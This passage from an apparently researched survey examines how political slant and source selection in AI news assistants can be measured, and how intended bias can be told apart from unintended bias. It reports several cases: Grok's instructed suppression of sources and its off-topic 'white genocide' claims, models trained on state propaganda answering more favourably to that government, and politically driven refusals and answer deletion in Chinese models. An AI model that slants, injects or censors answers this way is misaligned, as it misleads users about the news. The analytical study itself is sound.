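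The assistants' choice of outlets was fairly stable. Describing the reader as young or old, rich or poor, male or female, or left-wing or right-wing made no significant difference to the findings. When the team repeated ten requests to GPT-4o-Mini ten times each, the sets of links had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.8. This measure divides the number of links two sets share by the number of distinct links across both, so two lists of ten links that share nine score 9/11, or 0.82. The team did not run this test on the other two assistants.

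### Why Google News is not a neutral standard

Google News shows what a reader might have seen without an assistant, but it has its own ranking system. Minici and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found a left-leaning bias in Google's results. Their scale for outlets runs from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). If Google News averaged −0.8 and an assistant −0.4, the assistant would count as further right, although its sources would still lean left and be closer to the centre.

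Other evidence suggests that something like this may have happened. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations from real users' conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in spring 2025. Yang scored outlets by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their articles on Twitter, which requires no comparison with another search engine. The news citations leaned left for all three providers. This measure also has a weakness, because a plain news agency report counts as left-leaning if mostly Democrats share it.

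How reliable the assistants' sources appear depends on who rates the outlets. GPT-4o-Mini's sources were more factual than those of Google News according to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, while Claude's were slightly less factual and Gemini's were about the same. All three assistants had more reliable sources than Google News according to a list maintained by Wikipedia's editors. Claude's lower factuality only just reached significance with the first ratings and the result reversed with the second, so it is too weak to support a criticism of Claude.

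General search engines also show political bias. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral queries to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five countries before the 2024 European Parliament election. They counted the political names in the headlines and web addresses of the results. On all four engines, names from the radical right appeared more often than those from any other political group. The researchers compared Google's results with polls, the previous election and the parties' share of news coverage, and concluded that these did not explain the excess.

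An assistant can draw on left-leaning outlets and still mention many far-right names, because a left-leaning newspaper may write about the far right often and critically. The political lean of the sources therefore can't replace a count of names, and neither measures sentiment toward the people or groups named.

An assistant's news coverage may also resemble its search engine's results. In the American part of the same study, the issues that Microsoft's Copilot mentioned were very similar to those in results from Bing, the company's search engine. This evidence is thin because Copilot and ChatGPT together gave only 77 American answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports a test done with the rating company NewsGuard, similarly found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rates as search engines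 linked to them.

### Newer assistants and other questions

Whether assistants narrow the range of sources depends on how the range is measured. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries, many of them about entertainment and sport, to six AI search services and to Google and Bing. The AI services averaged 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 for the search engines. But the AI services spread their links slightly more evenly over websites, and 37% of the websites in the study appeared only in AI results. A person who reads one answer may therefore see fewer sources even if all users together see a wider range.

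The mix of news outlets a model cites depends heavily on its provider. Yang compared these mixes on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Pairs of models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different providers scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Averaging by family before comparing models is therefore even more important for assistants that search.

Access to articles explains some of these differences. Every question in the test by Suzgun and colleagues came from a BBC story, but GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of their answers, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against an AI company over such copying. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's higher rate may reflect a more permissive approach to collecting web pages. An assistant could therefore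 omit a person whom only the BBC interviewed because its developer respected the BBC's restrictions.

An assistant can use good sources and still give a poor answer. In May 2026, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four assistants with web search on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. AI judges calibrated on expert labels scored the answers.

| Assistant | Source quality (0–100) | Answers with no false claim | Answers judged neutral |
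|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 74.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 70.1% |

Claude had the best sources, but about two in five of its answers contained at least one claim that the judge marked false. Claude made more checkable claims per answer than GPT-5.5 (17 versus 14), which gave it more chances to be wrong, but this explains only a small part of the gap between them. The judge marked 4.3% of Claude's claims false, compared with 0.85% of GPT-5.5's. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge marked claims false too readily and the human experts often disagreed with one another about which claims were false (alpha 0.39).

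Among answers that failed the neutrality test and had a clear direction, those from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 usually leaned left, while Grok's usually leaned right. An audit that examines only the list of links, as Minici and colleagues' does, can't detect this.

### Turning place names into distances

Counting names can also show where an assistant's news comes from. In *Using LLMs for News*, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for "todays news" three times a day for six days in February 2026. They used a virtual private network to make each request appear to come from one of 18 countries, and collected 972 answers. NER software found the place names in each answer, and the team averaged the distances from those places to the user's apparent location. They scaled the averages from 0 (entirely local news) to 1 (the most distant).

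France scored 0.25 and Argentina 0.63. ChatGPT gave the most local answers in countries where internet use is high, with an average of 0.37. BhanuSree and colleagues conclude that the assistants favour news from the global North, even for users in the southern hemisphere.

The distances are weak evidence for this, because Argentina is far from most of the places that make world news. Suppose users in Paris and Buenos Aires receive the same answer, which names Washington, Brussels and Kyiv. The average distance to those places is about 2,800 km from Paris and 10,800 km from Buenos Aires, so the French user would appear to get much more local news. Scaling the results to between 0 and 1 doesn't correct this unless each country has its own scale. A better test would compare the user's average distance from the places in their own answer with their average distance from the places in answers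 sent to other countries. If the two averages are equal, the assistant has not adapted its news to the user's location.

A simpler count in the same study is more convincing because it doesn't depend on distance. The United States featured prominently in the answers for every location. The result still needs a baseline, such as how often the front pages of Argentine newspapers mention the country.

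The link with internet use is doubtful. The paper defines its high-use group as countries above 70% in one passage and above 90% in another. Kenya and India, where internet use is low, appeared often in the answers, while South Korea and Britain did not. BhanuSree and colleagues acknowledge that other factors must matter and that six days is a short period. All three assistants sometimes answered the English prompt in the local language, which could distort the counts because NER software for English would miss names in a Korean or Arabic answer.

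### One news item for 42 kinds of reader

The studies above compare assistants that may have drawn on different material. In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) instead gave models the same fresh news item and varied the user's stated identity. They used headlines and short descriptions from the BBC and Reuters, and tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with 42 identities, such as Muslim, veteran and rural American. A typical prompt was "I am Y. Tell me how this news article X impacts me." With seven such prompts per identity, each model gave 294 answers per news item.

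The study's most useful idea is to measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing in the prompt changes, and to subtract this ordinary variation:

score = max(0, D − N)

D is the average distance between answers to different identities, and N is the average distance between repeated answers to the same identity. The score is D minus N, with negative results set to zero. If D is 0.30 and N is 0.22, the score is 0.08, so most of the difference between readers would have occurred even if their identities were the same. Because negative results become zero, they can't cancel out positive results that occur by chance, and the average score over many news items will be slightly positive even for a model that treats all readers alike.

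The correction needs several answers to the same prompt, which Haque and colleagues collected for only some prompts. Their main tables give each model's "semantic sensitivity" but not its ordinary variation, so readers can't subtract that variation. Average sensitivity was 0.041 for OpenAI, 0.052 for Anthropic and 0.056 for Google, with overlapping margins of error.

The measure's name is also misleading. The reported setup represents each answer by TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. It measures overlap in vocabulary, so two answers that make the same point in different words look different. The published values are surprisingly low for such a measure, since 0.04 would mean that a student and a pensioner received almost the same words. The tables may instead contain another score that the paper describes, which measures how clearly the answers fall into two clusters.

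Sentiment came from VADER, a program that rates the mood of a whole text, so the study did not measure target sentiment.

The prompts also encourage the model to adapt its answer by asking how the news affects the reader, and the standing instructions tell it to avoid generic statements. A pensioner and a student who ask what a jobs report means for them should get different answers. Sensitivity was highest for prompts about which policies would directly influence the reader's life, where differences are easiest to justify. Haque and colleagues planned checks with no identity and with meaningless labels such as "Group A", which would help show how much of the variation comes from the form of the prompt.

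According to the paper, the scores can support a claim that a model "showed more or less response variation in the observed monitoring window" with the prompts and news used, but not that it is "globally fair, globally biased, or permanently better than another model". The same limits suit most studies that count entities.

### Separating the search from the writing

To find out how much of a gap comes from the sources, researchers can test the same assistants in two ways. First, they give every assistant the same retrieved articles and turn its search off. Then they ask the same question, preferably within the same hour, and let each assistant search for itself. Suppose two assistants, P and Q, name the Treasury in these shares of their answers about the sugar tax:

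| | Same articles | Own search |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant P | 45% | 60% |
| Assistant Q | 35% | 25% |
| Gap | 10 points | 35 points |

When the assistants are given the same articles, P still names the Treasury 10 points more often, so that part of the gap comes from how they write. The other 25 points appear only when they search. Each test needs repeated answers to measure ordinary variation, as in the correction above, and bootstrap intervals that resample whole topics.

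The result could depend on which articles the researchers supply. They can check this by saving the articles that each assistant found and giving them to the other:

| | P's articles | Q's articles |
|---|---|---|
| P writes | 60% | 35% |
| Q writes | 50% | 25% |

Here P's articles add 25 points for both assistants, and P scores 10 points higher than Q with either set of articles. Real results are unlikely to be so regular. If Q named the Treasury in only 30% of its answers from P's articles, those articles would add 25 points for P but 5 for Q, and there would be no single correct way to split the gap into a part due to the articles and a part due to the assistant.

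Researchers have used parts of this design to study accuracy. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), GPT models made good use of web search, but Gemini models rarely cited anything relevant. When the models received curated evidence instead, their average F1 score more than tripled.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave seven model configurations the same saved list of ten search results. Depending on the configuration, the model opened none of the pages and relied on the extracts in the list in 2.6% to 76% of searches. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 9.9% of searches with the saved list and 53.6% with its normal search. Supplying the full text of the articles removes this variation but makes the test less like normal use. It is therefore worth testing each assistant both with its normal search and with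 the full text of the articles from that search. If P named the Treasury in 60% of its answers when it searched but in 52% when it received the same articles in full, the 8-point difference would come from how it reads its search results.

Outlets' names can also influence the models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article on each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed the choices, and most of the larger models favoured whichever article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Instructing the models not to be biased did little to help. The assistants should therefore receive the shared articles once with the outlets' names and once without, to show whether P uses the Treasury's figures because of what the article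 contains or because of who published it.

Some assistants search only when required to. Zhang and colleagues found no cited websites in 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's. To account for this, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI answer service, tested comparison models with search optional and with search required. Testing assistants both ways would show whether P's extra mentions of the Treasury come from what it finds or from how often it searches.

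Citations are also an imperfect record of what an assistant read. The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's news answers, largely because of poor sourcing. A log of the pages the assistant opened is a better record, where the developer provides one. Even a complete log would show which pages the assistant used but not why. The search engine may have ranked them highly, a licence may have given the assistant access to them, or the developer may have instructed it to prefer them.

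## When a difference can be called intended

The clearest evidence that someone meant to slant a chatbot's answers is a written instruction to do so. Two such instructions were discovered in 2025 in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and neither discovery depended on counting entities, frames or sentiment.

### The instructions to Grok

In February 2025, users of X noticed that Grok's prompt, which xAI let them read, included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made it without asking anyone at the company. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that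 Musk had not been involved. He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025).

For several hours on 14 May, Grok's answers to unrelated questions brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that far-right groups promote. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then wrote about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its code review. The company also said it would publish Grok's system prompts for anyone to check, according to IT-Online.

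Entity counts would probably have picked up both changes. Musk and Trump might have appeared less often in answers about misinformation, and South Africa would have appeared in answers about baseball. But a name can also go missing because a search returned different pages, and a place can turn up everywhere without anyone having ordered it. Jais's frequent mentions of the UAE may simply come from its training examples. A researcher could have used the counts to decide where to look, but the evidence of intent was the instruction, because someone had to write it.

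An instruction in a prompt can also have little effect. To show that it caused the answers, a researcher would ask the same model the same questions with and without it. In Grok's case, the sudden change of behaviour in May and xAI's own explanation make it fairly safe to conclude that the instruction caused the answers.

### Whose intention it was

According to xAI, the February instruction reflected one employee's intention, not the company's. Babuschkin said the employee thought the change "would help", which leaves unclear whom or what it was supposed to help. The employee may have wanted to protect Musk, or may have thought that Grok was repeating an unfair accusation. Either way, the employee deliberately excluded a set of sources. This account comes only from xAI, which had an obvious interest in saying that the employee acted alone.

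Less is known about the change to Grok in May. Fortune (2025) asked xAI who had the authority to direct Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative, and the company did not immediately respond. xAI later said the change was unauthorized but did not name the person who made it.

An owner's opinions are weak evidence of a model's instructions. Some observers suspected Musk, who is from South Africa, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok has often contradicted him, for example on immigration and transgender issues. When Nolan's outlet asked about Musk in February, Grok answered that he "amplifies disinformation".

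In a third change, in July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this change to the company, so it is better evidence of a corporate decision than the other two, but weaker evidence of an intended slant. Users complained that Grok had moved to the right, but a developer who believes that most newspapers lean left could regard the same instruction as a correction. The wording shows that xAI wanted Grok to distrust the media, but whether that amounts to bias depends on how trustworthy the media are.

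### Causes that need no intention

Researchers rarely find an instruction showing that a difference was intended. Usually they have only the difference between two models' coverage, which could have several unplanned causes. The table gives a test for each of these causes and one for the system prompt.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | People label a sample without knowing which model wrote it | The gap shrinks or disappears |
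| Prompt wording | Make the same request in ten different ways | The gap changes size or direction with the wording |
| Retrieved sources | Give both models the same articles, with search turned off | The gap disappears |
| Query language | Ask one model the same questions in several languages, and translate the answers into one language before scoring them | The answers differ by language |
| System prompt | Run the same model with and without the developer's instructions | The slant appears only with them |
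| Feedback training | Compare a model from before and after this stage | Only the later version has the slant |
| Training data | Train copies of one model on different texts | The slant follows the texts |

Feedback training uses ratings of a model's answers to teach it which kind to give. Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela point out in *Echoes of Power* (2025) that it can introduce a bias "intentionally or unintentionally". Raters may reward polite, cautious answers without thinking about politics, yet the model may become more cautious about one party than another.

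The tests near the top are sensible to run first because they take little effort and work on any model. Suppose a classifier labels 30% of one model's mentions of Halloran, the fictitious health minister, as negative, and 10% of another's. When people label the same headlines, the figures are 26% and 12%, so classifier error accounts for 6 of the 20 points. Rewording the request makes no difference. When the researchers remove the first model's system prompt, its share falls from 26% to 14%, so the prompt accounts for 12 of the remaining 14 points.

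The researchers would then have to read the prompt. If it contains an order to criticise Halloran, somebody intended the slant. If it contains only a request for punchy headlines, the same 12 points could be an unforeseen side effect. The tests can show at which stage a slant enters a model, but not what the people who worked on that stage intended. A developer could also have chosen the training texts or written the raters' guidelines with a political aim, so tracing a slant to either doesn't rule out that the developer intended it.

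Outsiders can't run the last two tests on most commercial models because the developers don't publish the training data or the earlier versions. Outsiders can still vary the language of the question, and two groups of researchers have done this to study Chinese propaganda.

### The same questions in three languages

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*. They started with 1,200 news stories collected by a Taiwanese platform that tracks online trolls. They used a language model to turn each story into a general question without names, dates or places. For example, a report of layoffs at one factory might become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. The team then asked both models every question in Simplified Chinese (the script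 of mainland China), Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan) and English.

GPT-4o then labelled the 7,200 answers for Chinese state propaganda and for anti-US sentiment. The table shows how many of the 1,200 answers in each group received each label.

| Language | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 82 | 58 | 60 | 0 |
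| Traditional Chinese | 29 | 19 | 29 | 0 |
| English | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In Huang and colleagues' study, the language of the question made a far larger difference than the model, although they emphasise that DeepSeek produced about one and a half times as much propaganda in Chinese as OpenAI's model. OpenAI's model went from 2 answers labelled as propaganda in English to 58 in Simplified Chinese, and it is hard to imagine that OpenAI intended this. The language could also account for most of DeepSeek's 82 labelled answers in Chinese.

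The remaining gap between 82 and 58 is fragile. If we treat the answers as independent, it is 2.1 standard errors wide, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. The labels also contain errors. One person checked 60 answers from each model, and the published agreement figures fit a sample with 15 propaganda labels and 45 others, although the paper describes 30 of each. Of the 45 DeepSeek answers that GPT-4o had not labelled as propaganda, the annotator considered one to be propaganda. At that rate, GPT-4o would have missed about 25 of the 1,118 answers in Simplified Chinese that it did not label, which is as large as the gap between the models.

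GPT-4o's threshold was also low. It scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five features, including slogans and the handling of dissent, and a score of 1 on any feature was enough for the label. It scored each answer in its original language, so it may have recognised official phrases more easily in Chinese than in English. Translating all the answers into one language before scoring would show how much the language affected the scores.

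The models differ more clearly in their anti-US answers. DeepSeek gave 60 and the other model gave none in the same language, so language alone can't explain the difference. DeepSeek may have learned from different Chinese texts, or its later training may have encouraged such answers, and either effect may or may not have been intended. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares two finished models that differ in all these ways at once.

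### How state propaganda gets into a model

A model can learn to promote the Chinese government from its training data, even if the company that built it has no interest in doing so. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) traces how this happens in a series of studies.

The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese central government, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Chinese leader Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for long passages that matched these articles. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, contained a match, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3%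 and 24% contained a match, depending on the leader or institution.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. People had copied the rest elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked every official Chinese website would still collect most of the propaganda. The training data of commercial models evidently includes some of it too. Given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it correctly in 3% to almost 10% of cases.

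In the training data test from the table above, the team further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on different sets of Chinese documents to find out whether such text changes a model's answers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China "is a democratic country".

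Chinese text could favour China for reasons unrelated to the state, such as ordinary patriotism. To test this, Waight and colleagues trained other copies on random Chinese web pages and on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics from the same dates. Both made the answers more favourable, but less so than the scripted articles did. This is good evidence that the government's wording has an effect of its own. The size of that effect is less clear in commercial models, which are trained on the same articles mixed with vast amounts of other text. The team acknowledges that it doesn't know how well its experiment imitates the training of those models.

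With commercial models, the researchers could vary only the language of the question. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, then translated each pair of answers into the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time. Across 37 other countries, each with a language spoken mostly in that country, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

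Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive on its own and that each result has other possible explanations. Their case depends on how well the results fit together, and the training experiment is the strongest part of it. They repeated three of the six studies on the newest models available at publication and got similar results.

The slant in the model may be unplanned even though it came from deliberate propaganda. Officials wrote the scripts to influence newspaper readers and probably weren't thinking about language models. Newspapers printed the scripts, other websites copied the text, and automated programs collected it for training along with other web pages. Meta's model could repeat the scripts without Meta knowing they existed. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional".

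That could change, because governments now have a reason to write for models as well as for people. State media text is already abundant in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Developers now know about the problem, so a company that keeps training on such text without checking it can foresee the slant, even though it doesn't intend it.

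### Evidence from refusals

Refusals to answer can be stronger evidence of a developer's decisions than a favourable tone, though either can be unintended. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which even Western models avoided topics that China prohibits when asked in Simplified Chinese, but not when asked in Traditional Chinese, presumably because censors had removed those topics from much of the text written in Simplified Chinese.

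Pan and Xu checked whether the training text could explain why Chinese models refused many of their questions about Chinese politics. If it did, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and the rest. For propaganda, however, Huang and colleagues found that language mattered more than the model. The two results are compatible if a model's tone comes largely from its training text and its refusals largely from rules that the developer added.

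Chinese regulations that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that, for example, undermines national unity. Many services must pass a security assessment before public release. Like the instructions to Grok, these regulations are documentary evidence of intent, but the intent is the government's and companies have to comply. In Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the regulations, refused 10% of the questions in Chinese, while the three later ones refused between 32% and 60%. ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that the regulations caused the refusals.

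Comparing Chinese models with American ones can't show whether a difference is intended, because the models also differ in training data and design. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead compared each model with itself, keeping a political request the same and changing only the country in which it was set. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse if the country was China than if it was a foreign or fictional one. General caution about politics would not explain this gap, because it would have affected all the versions alike.

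The team also asked for help with organising people in support of the government. Chinese models refused these requests more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, although a model that had merely absorbed propaganda should have helped. The refusals match research on Chinese censors, who worry more about crowds than about criticism. Liu and colleagues still don't claim to know whether this pattern comes from the training data, later training or a filter.

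Researchers can sometimes see a filter working. Pacheco and colleagues asked DeepSeek's website 50 questions about world politics, and it refused to answer six. They saw the model start to write an answer before the site replaced it with a suggestion to change the subject. Training data can't delete a half-written answer, so somebody must have built a separate system to do it. This is the closest that the behavioural evidence described here comes to proof of a deliberate restriction. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek's managers wanted the restriction or were only obeying the law.

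### Judging bias by its effect or by its purpose

Researchers disagree on whether censorship and bias must be intentional by definition. Pan and Xu define censorship as restrictions that a government orders and companies carry out. Noels and colleagues also call censorship "deliberate" at first, but drop that requirement for their measurements.

One position is that bias should be judged by its effect on readers, whatever the cause. A reader who learns about the cost of the sugar tax but not the health argument is equally uninformed whether a manager ordered the omission or the model picked it up from old newspapers. Requiring proof of intent would also favour secretive companies. xAI's users found the February instruction because they could read the prompt, and a company that hid its prompts would have been harder to accuse.

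This position also requires evidence of an effect on readers. Counting names and tones in a text doesn't measure that, so it takes an experiment with people. Huang and colleagues cite one in which undecided American voters talked with ChatGPT, and their declared support shifted by 3.9 percentage points after five exchanges. Nobody has shown that a higher mention ratio for the Treasury would have a similar effect. An effect isn't necessarily harmful, since accurate articles also change people's minds.

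The opposing position is that a difference should be called bias only if there is a justified standard for what the text should have contained, or evidence that someone meant to slant it. Every writer selects what to include, so two honest writers will always differ, and the difference doesn't show which one is at fault. Even the careful comparison by Waight and colleagues shows only that answers in Chinese are more favorable to the Chinese government than answers in English, and the English answers could be slanted too. Calling the difference bias also implies that somebody is at fault, and a developer who did nothing deliberate may reasonably object.

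Evidence of purpose isn't enough to show bias without a standard of fair coverage, though. A developer who tells a model to present both sides of every dispute is shaping its answers on purpose, but few people would call that bias. The July instruction to Grok is hard to judge for the same reason. Both positions therefore need such a standard, and the main disagreement is about what else to require.

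Any further evidence required should depend on how the finding will be used. A newsroom choosing a model to draft headlines needs to know whether the headlines will mislead its readers, and the developer's motives hardly matter. A regulator who wants to punish a company for manipulation needs evidence that the company decided to produce the difference. Most counting studies can help the newsroom if they add a standard for what counts as misleading, but they give the regulator very little evidence.

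Bang and colleagues sometimes use words that suggest intent. They define framing as deliberate and write that frequent mention of an entity can be interpreted as a framing "technique", which implies that someone is using it. Their counts can't detect deliberation, so leaving out the word "deliberate" would not have changed the results, and readers would have been less likely to infer a motive.

### Intent in an executive order and a state inquiry

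In the United States, the distinction now has legal consequences. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs.

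The order therefore covers both a model's output and its developer's intent. A developer could breach the requirement to be truthful and neutral by accident, because it applies to what the model produces. The ban on encoding judgments concerns intent, so a count of entities or frames could not establish a breach. An agency would need the system prompt, the guidelines for feedback training or similar records. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance. The office issued it in December 2025, telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts for language models.

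The rule also exempts judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", which could lead to odd results. Grok's February instruction was plainly an intentional slant, but xAI might have argued that the exception applied because any user could read it. A company would have no such defence for a milder instruction in a secret prompt. The exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent hidden manipulation, but it doesn't protect people who never look at the prompt, probably most users.

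Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, made a similar complaint in July 2025. He asked Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain why chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

A ranking like this is very weak evidence that a company intended anything. The chatbot might give a different order if asked again or in different words, and there is no agreed standard for the correct order. If chatbots from several companies give the same ranking, the most likely reason is that they learned from similar articles, since otherwise each company would have had to give the same instruction separately. The user also asked for a judgment, so the ranking might well fall under the exception in the executive order.

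A better investigation would ask the question many times, in several wordings, with and without each model's system prompt. If Trump came last only with the system prompt, the attorney general would have good reason to demand a copy of it. If he came last either way, the next step would be to request the guidelines that the companies gave to the people who rated their models' answers.
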